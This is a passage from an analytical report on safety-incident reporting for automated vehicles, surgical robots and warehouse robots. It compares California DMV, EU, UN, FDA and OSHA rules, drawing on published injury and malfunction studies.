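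Still, the form is a big improvement on social media posts. It has fields for how long the car was stopped, what staff tried, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on railway tracks. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, welcomed the fields on emergency crews and rail. The form also has a code for several cars from the same company that block a lane at the same time, but only if they are within 50 metres of each other. In a citywide failure, two cars a street apart might not qualify, though an analyst could still find the pattern from the times and coordinates of a commercial fleet.

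#### System failures

The system-failure report is the closest replacement for the disengagement report. Companies must report a test driver's takeover after a malfunction "irrespective of the results of simulations", so Waymo could no longer leave out a takeover just because its simulator predicted a harmless outcome.

The form also lists standard causes, including software, hardware, weather, construction, other road users and loss of communication. That should spare researchers some of the work of interpreting stock phrases. But the company still decides whether the driver was responding to a malfunction, and the rules do not routinely require a log of every takeover that the DMV could use to check that decision.

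This measure leaves out driverless cars because they have no test driver to take over. The California State Assembly says that companies must report system failures under both testing and deployment permits, but the legal text is narrower. Suppose a driverless car's main sensor fails on a busy road and the car pulls safely into a parking space. The company has no system failure to report because no driver took over, and no immobilization to report because the car is out of the travel lane. The car responded correctly to the fault, but a regulator would want to know if the same sensor failed 200 times in a month.

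#### Hard braking

A test car's braking is reportable only if the automated system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (m/s), or about 7 mph, on a public road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The deceleration must also exceed 5 metres per second squared (m/s²), roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second.

The table applies this definition to five cases, with constant braking in each.

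| Speed limit | Braking | Drop in speed | Reportable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 mph | 4.9 m/s² until the car stops from 35 mph | 15.6 m/s | No |
| 35 mph | 5.1 m/s² until the car stops from 35 mph | 15.6 m/s | Yes |
| 35 mph | 5.5 m/s² for half a second | 2.75 m/s | No |
| 35 mph | 6.1 m/s² for half a second | 3.05 m/s | Yes |
| 25 mph | 8 m/s² until the car stops from 25 mph | 11.2 m/s | No |

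The first two cars need 25 and 24 metres to stop, so a one-metre difference determines whether the DMV receives a report. Any threshold produces cases like that. Leaving out slower streets is more serious, because many residential streets have a 25 mph limit and these reports will never include a car that brakes at the last moment for a child there.

The California DMV raised its proposed thresholds because it did not want harmless manoeuvres to mislead the public. It limited the rule to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. This is reasonable if the main concern is cars being hit from behind after braking needlessly. The Assembly cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. NHTSA also investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking and closed the case in August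 2024 after a software recall. But the rule provides little information about near misses with pedestrians on slow streets.

A company could program its cars to brake at no more than 4.9 m/s² except in an emergency. Drivers behind might prefer this, and it would be harmless if the cars also started braking earlier. Otherwise, the company would be lengthening stopping distances to improve its figures. A car that fails to brake at all also produces no braking report, so a low count can mean smooth driving or missed hazards.

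The California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* has a field for the type of object that triggered the braking, and one option is "no recognized object". That should help investigators find some cases of false braking. But the field records what the software detected. If the software classifies a shadow as a pedestrian, the company will report a pedestrian, and the braking will look justified unless someone watches the video.

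Hard-braking rates are also difficult to compare, because companies report hard braking only on roads with limits of 35 mph or more but report only their total mileage. Suppose companies A and B each drive 100,000 miles. A drives 80,000 on the faster roads and reports 40 hard stops, while B drives 20,000 on them and reports 20. A's rate is twice B's over all miles but half of B's on the faster roads. Reporting mileage separately for the faster and slower roads would fix this, and the companies' cars already record their location.

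The largest gap is commercial service. An applicant for a deployment permit must submit its hard-braking events from the previous 12 months, but it no longer has to file the regular reports for the cars it then deploys. The DMV will therefore get the least braking data from the fleets that carry the most passengers, a weakness the disengagement reports also had.

#### Mileage and crashes

The new rules' biggest improvement on the old ones is mileage reporting. Commercial operators now have to report each car's autonomous miles every quarter, a figure NHTSA declined to request. A company could still lower its crash or immobilization rate without changing its software, by sending empty cars around quiet streets at night. Breaking the miles down by time of day, road type and whether the car carried passengers would make that easier to detect.

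For crashes in California, companies must give the DMV the full report they file with NHTSA, including the parts NHTSA keeps confidential. They can ask the DMV to withhold trade secrets from the public, but they must justify each redaction. They must also tell the DMV when they had no crashes, which NHTSA stopped requiring in 2025.

The DMV can ask for camera footage and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash, and companies must keep the sensor data for three years. But a recording that ended at the impact would have missed the dragging in the Cruise case. Although the DMV can request other records, it would be simple to extend the rule to a fixed period after the crash.

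California also adopted the weaknesses of NHTSA's thresholds. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing agencies, warned NHTSA in May 2026 that nobody would have to report a low-damage crash in which another vehicle hits the automated one, even if the automated car failed to notice the other vehicle and get out of its way.

California's rule keeps the June 2025 requirements of NHTSA's order in force in the state if the order is "rescinded". It does not cover expiry, and the order will expire in April 2028 unless extended. The DMV evidently wants the reports to continue, but a company could argue that expiry is different from rescission.

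The police provide a partial outside check. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice when an automated car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as a priority. Officers have to send the DMV a copy only if they did not stop the car, so after an ordinary traffic stop the DMV may depend on the company to pass on a complaint about its own car. According to the Assembly, the rules set no specific penalty for a notice, but the DMV can suspend a deployment permit if a company submits incorrect or misleading data.

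### European and UN rules

European regulators require reports on a broader set of events. Under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant "occurrences". These include serious collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, failure to reach a safe stop, cybersecurity problems, and faulty maintenance. They also include interactions with a remote operator that involve major failures of the vehicle or its automated system.

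Under the European rules, companies must report the most serious occurrences within a month, compared with NHTSA's five days, and include others in a yearly report. But the European list would cover a driverless car that parks safely after a sensor fails, which California's periodic reports miss. It also has no 5 m/s² or 35 mph threshold that a company could stay under to avoid reporting.

Because the European requirement is broad, manufacturers have to judge which events were relevant to safety, and two companies may judge differently, as they did with disengagements. California's braking rule is narrow, but a computer can apply it to every car in the same way. The European reports also go to government authorities, and there is no public database like NHTSA's, so outside researchers are less likely to find inconsistencies.

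The United Nations has been preparing similar rules for a much larger group of countries. Its draft regulation on automated driving systems would require prompt notice of serious occurrences, fuller follow-up reports and periodic summaries. The UN's working group on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote in June. New UN vehicle regulations normally take at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so nobody would have to file a report under this one before early 2027, even if it passed in June. The United States does not belong to the 1958 agreement under which countries apply these regulations, so American companies would have to follow it only for vehicles they want approved elsewhere.

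## Surgical robots and medical-device reporting

Surgeons have operated with robots for more than two decades, and the robots' makers have had to report deaths, injuries and malfunctions throughout. The best-known model is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive. A surgeon sits at a console, and the robot's arms copy the surgeon's hand movements with small instruments inside the patient. According to Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026), surgeons had used the da Vinci on more than 20 million people by the end of 2025.

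For reporting purposes, the da Vinci surgical robot is a lot like a teleoperated general-purpose robot. A person controls its movements, and it works on a customer's premises, where its maker, Intuitive, may have nobody in the room when something goes wrong. American law deals with this by giving the maker and the hospital separate duties to report.

### Who has to report what

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has required device makers to file reports since December 1984. A 1990 law extended the requirement to hospitals, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting*. The table is based on the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

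| Who reports | Event | To whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maker | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA | 30 days |
| Maker | A malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
| Maker | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
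| Importer | A death or serious injury | FDA and maker | 30 days |
| Importer | A malfunction of the kind above | Maker | 30 days |
| Hospital | A death | FDA and maker | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | Maker, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |

Suppose a surgical robot's arm moves without a command. If it tears an artery and the patient dies, the hospital and the manufacturer must both report the death to the FDA. If the patient recovers after a repair, the hospital has to report the injury only to the manufacturer, which must then report it to the FDA. The hospital also sends the FDA a summary of its death and injury reports each January. If the arm hits nothing, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone, and the manufacturer has to report the malfunction only if it finds out.

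Under *21 CFR Part 803* (2024), an organisation "becomes aware" of an event when an employee has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event has occurred. For a device maker, this can be any employee. NHTSA's definition of notice is broader, since it arguably covers unread crash data on a server. But device makers must also keep every complaint on file, including spoken ones, and assess whether it describes a reportable event.

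The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Each entry gives the device, the type of event, the dates, a free-text description and any comments from the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can also file reports voluntarily. None of these rules is specific to robots, though Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA has made guidance on surgical robots a priority for fiscal year 2027.

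### What MAUDE contains on surgical robots

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, searched more than 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013 for the names of surgical robots and their makers. They removed duplicates, extracted details from the free text with language-processing software, and checked the results by hand. That left 10,624 events: 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries, 8,061 malfunctions, and 1,028 with another label or none. In 160 cases, the reporter mentioned an injury in the description but filed the event as a malfunction or "other".

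The researchers also had to extract the surgical team's interventions from the descriptions. Sometimes the team restarted the robot, converted the operation (finished it by another technique), or postponed it. The table counts these interventions; one event can appear in several rows or columns.

| Problem | Events | Injuries | Deaths | Restarts | Conversions | Postponements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
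| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 231 | 330 | 133 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 53 | 145 | 94 |
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 3 | 38 | 5 |
| Sparking instruments or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Instruments moving or failing without a command | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 31 | 93 | 21 |
| All events, including other kinds | 10,624 | 1,391 | 144 | 334 | 780 | 270 |

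The problems that injured the most patients differed from those that most often stopped the operation. Sparking and damaged tip covers injured 193 patients but led to only 18 conversions, while system errors led to 330 conversions and 23 injuries. A regulator would have had to count both injuries and interventions to catch most of the burns and give the system errors enough attention.

System errors are also partly a sign that the robot's safety mechanisms are working. The da Vinci raises one when it detects a fault it can't clear by itself, so a more cautious design would produce more of them. The surgical team then has to restart the robot or carry on without it. Makers of industrial robots call this kind of halt a protective stop.

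#### Trends

Reported events averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations from 2004 to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013. Injuries and deaths together stayed close to 83 per 100,000 from 2007 onwards. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the rise came partly from a 2012 change in how Intuitive reported malfunctions, mostly broken instrument cables, and partly from publicity about the robot's safety in early 2013. An FDA official quoted in Claims Journal (2013) also warned that more reports did not necessarily mean a higher rate of problems.

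Heart, chest, head and neck operations had 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000, compared with 5.7 for gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Sicker patients and harder operations probably explain much of this gap. A single rate for the da Vinci would therefore depend heavily on which operations surgeons used it for, and a general-purpose robot will do a much wider range of jobs.

*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) found 66,651 da Vinci reports in MAUDE from January 2015 to June 2025. It calculated a rate of 420 reports per 100,000 operations, including 55.2 reports of injuries and 3.1 of deaths. The da Vinci SP had about 30 times the rate of reported injuries of the X and Xi models, and about six times the rate of reported deaths. The SP may be riskier, but surgeons may also use it for different operations, or Intuitive may report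 problems with a newer model more thoroughly. Deaths are harder to overlook than injuries, which could be why the gap in deaths was smaller.

### What the database left out

#### The number of operations

MAUDE doesn't record how many operations went well. Alemzadeh and colleagues took the number of US operations from Intuitive's annual reports and, for the earlier years, measured it from graphs in the company's investor presentations. They assumed that nearly all operations outside gynaecology, urology and general surgery were on the heart, chest, head or neck.

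Their overall rate was about 610 reports per 100,000 operations. Hsieh and Huang's rate of 420 is almost a third lower, but the two may not be comparable. Hsieh and Huang divided by 15.9 million operations, and Intuitive's announcement of 20 million patients worldwide suggests that this is a global figure. If 60% of the 15.9 million operations took place in the United States, and nearly all the reports came from there, the American rate would be about 700.

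Intuitive has better data because it keeps a database of its customers' operations. The surgeon Marco Paciotti used that database to study 1,835,192 operations with the da Vinci X and Xi models in 2022, according to a summary of his conference talk (Pham, 2025, *AUA 2025*). The system generated at least one troubleshooting alert in 2.45% of them, or about 45,000 operations. MAUDE received an average of about 6,300 da Vinci reports a year over the period that Hsieh and Huang studied.

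Surgical teams abandoned 70 per 100,000 operations in Intuitive's database, compared with 2.1 per 100,000 in MAUDE. The two sources probably define an abandoned operation differently, and many of these cases may not have met the FDA's criteria for reporting. Still, a regulator that relied on MAUDE would have a poor idea of how often the robot fails during surgery, and the company already had a much fuller count.

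#### The cause

Alemzadeh and colleagues manually reviewed the 86 deaths reported before 2013. The people who filed the reports attributed 43 deaths to the ordinary risks of surgery, 10 to the patient's medical history and 6 to mistakes by staff. The other 27 reports gave no usable cause. Of 410 injuries, 62% involved a malfunction.

The events do not fit neatly into those categories. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error that a restart could not clear. The surgeon decided to work the camera by hand instead of converting the operation. The operation then ran very long, and the patient was injured. The researchers thought that the part, the training, the troubleshooting procedure and possibly the surgeon's decision had all contributed.

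Martin Makary, then a surgeon at Johns Hopkins University, gave the harder example of a surgeon who accidentally cuts the aorta because the robot's controls don't convey how firm it is. The hospital could call this the surgeon's error and never report it. Makary argued that such injuries should count as device-related because they are more common in robotic surgery. That seems right for an early-warning system, since a machine's designers should be told when many trained people make the same mistake with it.

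#### Events that nobody reported

Makary, Michol Cooper and other researchers at Johns Hopkins checked MAUDE against court records and news stories. *Robotic surgery complications underreported, Johns Hopkins Study suggests* (2013) describes eight cases that companies had not reported properly. Five never reached the FDA, and two arrived only after the press had covered them. Most injuries never lead to a lawsuit or a news story, so the researchers could find only a fraction of the missing reports this way.

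Hospitals' own studies suggest a much larger gap. They found malfunctions in an average of about 3% of robotic operations, according to Alemzadeh and colleagues, which is six times the rate in MAUDE. Some of those malfunctions were probably too minor to meet the FDA's test.

The hospitals' duty to report has not filled the gap. About 98% of the robot reports came from makers and distributors, and Alemzadeh and colleagues describe the rest as voluntary. If so, the requirement that hospitals report deaths directly to the FDA added almost nothing to the database. In late 2015 the FDA inspected 17 hospitals, mostly because of problems with other devices, and faulted 12 for late or missing reports. It had picked hospitals with known safety problems, so the share is not typical. KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths* reports the FDA's view that staff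 often did not know the rules. Makary had told CMAJ News (2013) that the reporting law had "no teeth", and the FDA planned no further action against the 12 hospitals.

#### Late reports

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million manufacturers' reports on all kinds of medical devices from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% within 30 days of learning about the event and 9% after more than six months. The late reports included 1,004 deaths, and three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

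BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* counts over 1.2 million adverse event reports as late. More than half of those had missing or invalid dates, so nobody knows whether they were late. Among reports with usable dates, 84% were on time. A form that rejected invalid dates would have removed most of the uncertainty.

*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study that found the FDA had let some companies send incomplete, inaccurate and late information. The researchers estimated that this led to an undercount of at least 12,000 events.

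#### Reports that the public could not see

Starting in 1997, the FDA let some device makers report well-known problems in quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. The agency granted 108 of these exemptions, according to Shuren's *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. The spreadsheets did not go into MAUDE, the FDA's public database. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* found that in 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions with surgical staplers, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000.

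Intuitive had a related exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits. Within months of the Johns Hopkins criticism, the FDA let the company file a single public report covering about 1,400 alleged injuries, some dating back to 2004. Alemzadeh and colleagues had counted 1,391 injuries in 14 years. That one report could represent about as many injured patients as all the others combined, although allegations in lawsuits can be false and some of the injuries may already have been in MAUDE. Alemzadeh told KFF Health News that she had not known about the exemption.

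The FDA ended the spreadsheet programme in 2019, after Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News) exposed its scale, and released the old data that June. ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* puts the total at more than 6 million reports, while KFF Health News puts it at 5.7 million. Makers of 87% of device types can still report malfunctions in batches (Kaiser Health News, 2019). These batches are public, but counting each entry as one event gives too low a total. In December 2019, a separate exemption still kept reports of deaths linked to heart devices out of public view (Jewett, 2019, *Reports Of Patients’ Deaths Linked To Heart Devices Lurk Below Radar*).

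The FDA had a decent reason for accepting summaries. A former official told KFF Health News that about 15 staff had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Robot makers could easily produce a similar volume of repetitive reports. Batching repeated, minor malfunctions would be fine if the public could see the number of events in each batch and researchers could get the individual records.

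### What would work for general-purpose robots

The FDA's test for malfunctions is the feature most worth copying. Under the same test, if a household robot's gripper opened by mistake and dropped a pan of boiling water in an empty kitchen, the maker would have to report it because the same fault could scald someone next time. The maker would not have to report a dropped towel. The test captures many near misses without requiring regulators to define how close to harm an incident must come. Malfunctions made up three quarters of the surgical-robot reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues found.

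The FDA's definition of a malfunction also suits robots with learned software, because it includes a device's failure to perform as intended, even if no part has broken. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counts over 1,460 events in the FDA's MAUDE database involving devices that use machine learning, about 92% of them malfunctions. Some were software or data problems that could have led to a wrong diagnosis. California's system-failure reports leave companies more room to argue about whether a failure with no broken part counts.

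The test is weak because the word "likely" leaves the maker to judge which malfunctions to report. Intuitive's change of practice on broken cables shows how much the number of reports can change when a company revises its judgement. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing examples of malfunctions that must always be reported.

Requiring both makers and users to report is also worthwhile, but the FDA's version loses much of the benefit. Hospitals report serious injuries only to the maker, so the FDA may not see the hospital's account until the annual summary. If hospitals and makers both reported to the FDA right away, it could spot injuries that a maker had failed to report.

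Harm from general-purpose robots can be easier to report than harm from surgical robots, because surgical patients are often already ill and it can be hard to tell whether the robot harmed them. The cause is much clearer when a warehouse robot crushes a healthy person's finger. But reports on many general-purpose robots would have to establish whether software or a remote operator was in control at the moment of harm, which is unnecessary for the da Vinci because a surgeon moves its instruments throughout the operation.

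The hospital's duty to report is the hardest part of this system to apply to general-purpose robots. Hospitals have medical records, trained staff and a unit of work that is easy to count, the operation, yet they still fail to report. Employers at least have a separate duty to record injuries to their workers. A family has no such duty, and no records, trained staff or countable unit of work. Even the FDA doesn't require doctors' offices to report. The FDA also has more power over manufacturers, because it approves most devices on condition that their makers report. No American agency has to approve the safety of a household robot before it goes on sale.

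## Warehouse robots and workplace-injury records

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the rules for the injury records that many American employers must keep. Companies are trying out humanoid robots in factories and warehouses, so these records will probably include some of the earliest injuries from general-purpose robots. Those injuries will be hard to find because OSHA doesn't ask whether a robot was involved.

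### What employers must record and report

OSHA's *29 CFR part 1904, Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* partly exempts most employers, including those with ten or fewer workers and those in certain industries, from keeping injury records. They have to keep them only if OSHA or the Bureau of Labor Statistics tells them to in writing. Employers that do have to keep a log, such as Amazon, have seven days to enter any work injury that leads to death, days away from work, restricted duties, a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), an investigation of Amazon by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff, lists these criteria for a "recordable" injury.

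OSHA's *29 CFR Part 1904* states at the outset that recording an injury doesn't mean the employer was at fault or broke a rule. That removes one reason to hide an injury, though a company with a high injury rate may still get bad press.

Employers have to tell OSHA directly about only the worst cases. The table follows OSHA's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*.

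| Event | Deadline | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 8 hours | The worker must die within 30 days of the incident |
| Admission to hospital | 24 hours | Only for treatment, not observation or tests, and only within 24 hours of the incident |
| Amputation | 24 hours | Includes a lost fingertip, even without bone loss; only within 24 hours of the incident |
| Loss of an eye | 24 hours | Only within 24 hours of the incident |

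The deadline runs from when the employer or its agent learns of the event. Under an earlier version of the rule, described in OSHA's *Reporting Fatalities and Severe Injuries/Illnesses*, employers had to report hospital admissions only if three or more workers were admitted after the same incident. A robot arm usually hits one person at a time, so OSHA would have heard about very few of these injuries unless the worker died.

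If a mobile robot knocks over a warehouse worker and breaks her wrist, and the emergency department sets the bone and sends her home, the employer must log the injury but doesn't have to report it to OSHA. If the robot takes off the tip of her finger, the employer must report it to OSHA within a day. If it stops against her leg and leaves a bruise, the employer doesn't have to log it.

An urgent report must contain eight items: the name of the establishment, the place, the time, the type of event, the number of workers hurt, their names, a contact person and a brief description. None of these items is about the machine, so an employer could probably satisfy the rule by writing "hand caught in equipment" about an injury from a humanoid robot. NHTSA's crash form, by contrast, has fields for the automation's version and whether it was engaged.

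OSHA's public list of accidents, *Accident Search Results*, is no more specific. It gives a date, an industry code and a one-line description for each case, and marks the fatal ones. It has no column for the robot's model, its software, or whether the robot was running by itself, under manual control or switched off. A search for "robot" returns the case of a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024 and that of a worker who died of natural causes in April 2023.

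### Studies of robot deaths and injuries

#### Deaths from 1992 to 2017

Larry Layne, a researcher at the federal National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the government's census of fatal work injuries for deaths involving robots. The census draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents, so it doesn't depend on the employer alone. Because it had no code for robots, Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

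He found 41 deaths in 26 years. The robot was fixed in place in 34 of them, and a robot moving under its own power made contact with the worker in 32. The definition was fairly broad, since it would have included someone who fell from a height while repairing a robot.

At least 24 of the workers died while somebody was doing maintenance on the robot. The description gave the type of maintenance in 17 of those cases, and 12 of the 17 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Many operators would think of these interventions as routine. But a worker who frees a stuck part has to go past the robot's guards, and the robot may start again. In one case that NIOSH and its state partners investigated, a worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it reactivated and crushed him. A safety regulator could therefore use a count of jams even in a year when nobody got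 hurt.

The true number of deaths is probably higher than 41. The census removes brand names from its descriptions, so a search for a well-known robot model would find nothing. The search would also miss a description that said only "machine" unless it used one of the other keywords. Improvements in the descriptions can also look like changes in the accidents. The descriptions mentioned maintenance in 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and in 73% of the later ones, but the share that gave the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%. Workers may have been dying during maintenance just as often before 2005, but the descriptions mentioned it less often.

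#### Severe injuries and compensation claims

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of these, with 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23, with 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet. The researchers had to work out what had happened from the employers' short narratives, and asked for more structured and detailed narratives.

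That is about ten accidents a year for the whole country. A second NIOSH team found far more in one state by using a source that includes less severe injuries. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) did a keyword search of injured workers' claims to the state's insurance fund. Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 possible cases and kept 1,076, or about 54 a year. Of these claims, 85% involved a week or less off work.

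Even the Ohio claims, which describe the circumstances in one to three sentences, often lacked basic facts about the robot. In 55% of cases the researchers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they could not tell whether it had power. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes*, an analysis of 303 accident reports, put more than 60% of the accidents in a group it called "unexpected activation". To prevent these accidents, an investigator needs to know what state the robot was in, including whether it had power, and what made it move. Suresh and colleagues suggest including the robot's model number in reports, which would at least let someone look up other facts about it.

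Only four of the Ohio claims came from transport, warehousing and utilities combined. That count can't fairly represent warehouse robots. Their biggest users are very large employers, and most very large employers insure themselves, so their workers' claims never reach the state fund.

Robot-related injury claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, even though robots were becoming more common. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped. The standards probably did help, but the number of claims also depends on how many people work near robots and which employers use the state fund. The researchers could not calculate a claim rate because they lacked reliable employee counts for every company.

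#### Why there is no rate per robot-hour

Calculating an injury rate per robot-hour requires a reasonably complete count of injuries and a count of the hours that robots ran. These studies have incomplete injury counts and no data on hours. Employers don't tell OSHA how many robots they own or how long they run them.

Calculating an accident rate requires knowing how many hours the robots run as well as how many there are. A robot that works one eight-hour shift on weekdays runs for about 2,000 hours a year, while one that never stops runs for 8,760. Suppose a country has 300,000 robots and ten severe accidents a year. The rate is 1.7 accidents per 100 million robot-hours if every robot works one shift, but 0.4 if they all run without a break. Nobody could tell from the accident reports which figure was closer, and the same uncertainty would make any comparison between two makers unreliable.

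Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 27 to 49 accidents a year in South Korea, several times the figure from American severe injury reports. South Korean factories use a lot of robots, but the difference may come mostly from what each country requires employers to report.

Economists have come closest to a rate with robot density, the number of robots per worker in an industry. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, summarises a study of 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries, which linked a 10% rise in density to a 2% fall in injuries. This is decent evidence that robots take over some dangerous work. But the study counts all injuries in an industry, including those with no robot nearby, so it doesn't show how often robots hurt people.

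In CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, investigators in Washington State say they also searched for robot injuries by keyword and that a standard classification would help. Layne reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots. Separate codes would take little work to add and would save researchers from reading thousands of descriptions, but they still wouldn't record the robot's software, operating mode or hours of operation.

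### Injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses

Employers' logs are more useful for comparing whole sites. OSHA publishes injury data from individual warehouses, along with the hours people worked there. The usual rate is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is equivalent to 100 full-time workers at 2,000 hours each. A site with 65 injuries in 2 million hours has a rate of 6.5 per 100 full-time workers. Because the rate is based on hours worked by people, it stays the same if a site doubles its robots and nothing else changes.

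Amazon has both robotic and conventional warehouses, and comparisons of their injury rates have produced conflicting results. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) describes an analysis by the news organisation Reveal of internal Amazon records covering more than 150 sites. Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury and said that its own generous recovery time inflated the numbers. According to Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety* (2023), Amazon reported that recordable injuries were 15% lower at robotic sites in 2022 and that injuries leading to time off were 18% lower.

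Both could be right, since they cover different years and count different things. According to the Senate committee's staff, the sites also handle different goods, with robots at the warehouses for smaller items and larger items sent to other buildings. Lifting a television and picking 300 phone cases an hour are likely to injure people in different ways, with or without a robot.

#### Fewer severe injuries and more minor ones

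Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, separated injuries by severity, counting an injury as severe if it caused the worker to miss work. They studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Non-severe injuries included sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems that often led to lighter duties.

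Robots can raise or lower the total, depending on the mix of injuries a site starts with. The table applies the two percentages to three invented conventional sites, each with eight injuries per 100 workers.

| Conventional site (severe + non-severe) | Same site with robots | Change in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 + 2 = 8 | 3.6 + 3.5 = 7.1 | −11% |
| 5 + 3 = 8 | 3.0 + 5.3 = 8.3 | +4% |
| 3 + 5 = 8 | 1.8 + 8.9 = 10.7 | +33% |

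In all three cases, a regulator that looked only at time off work would see a 40% improvement, whereas the total alone could lead it to conclude that robots help, hurt or make little difference.

The researchers attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to a faster pace of work. Robots carry the shelves to the workers, who no longer walk between aisles and can pick goods almost continuously. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that the researchers read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting but more repetitive, with expected pick rates sometimes two to three times as high. The rise in non-severe injuries was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day, which also fits the explanation that a faster pace causes injuries.

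The study counted an injury as severe if the worker missed a day, which depends on both the injury and whether the employer has light work to offer. A strained back counts as non-severe if the worker spends a week dusting shelves, but as severe if no such job is available and she stays at home. If robotic sites offered light duty more readily, some of the apparent shift from severe to minor injuries could reflect how managers treated injured workers. That seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, particularly the increase at busy times.

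The same problem affects Amazon's own figures. In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon said that from 2019 to 2023 its rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% and its rate of lost-time injuries by 75%. Lost-time injuries may have fallen more because injuries became much milder or because Amazon moved more injured workers to light duty. Most likely both happened, and the two rates can't show how much each contributed.

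#### Why reports of robot contact would miss these injuries

A reporting scheme limited to the obvious cases, in which a robot hits or crushes a person or drops something on them, would miss the injuries that increased most in the Burtch study. A worker can strain her back after thousands of picks without ever touching a robot, while the robot works as intended. Her employer would have no "robot incident" to report, though she might not have been hurt if the robot hadn't set the pace.

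An internal Amazon project called Elderwand examined workers who pick goods at robotic sites. It estimated that keeping each worker to 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift could limit back injuries. The average was 2,398, according to the Senate committee's staff, who obtained the project's report.

The staff also cite the project's estimate that this limit would cut the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. The estimate seems to assume that risk falls in proportion to the number of items, since going from 2,398 items to 1,940 is also a cut of 19.1%. But the project also found that each extra 100 items raised injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, the limit would cut risk by only 3% to 4%, which is a much weaker argument for it, though a 4% cut would still matter in a workforce of hundreds of thousands.

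Amazon did not adopt the limit. It says that a trial of enforced breaks did not work, and that a Washington State judge, after six weeks of testimony, found that the state had not shown Amazon's pace of work to be hazardous. The company also argues that it sped up deliveries by moving goods closer to customers, and that injuries fell over the same period. That is a fair point about the company as a whole, but it is weak evidence about pickers at robotic sites, whose work could have sped up while other jobs became safer.

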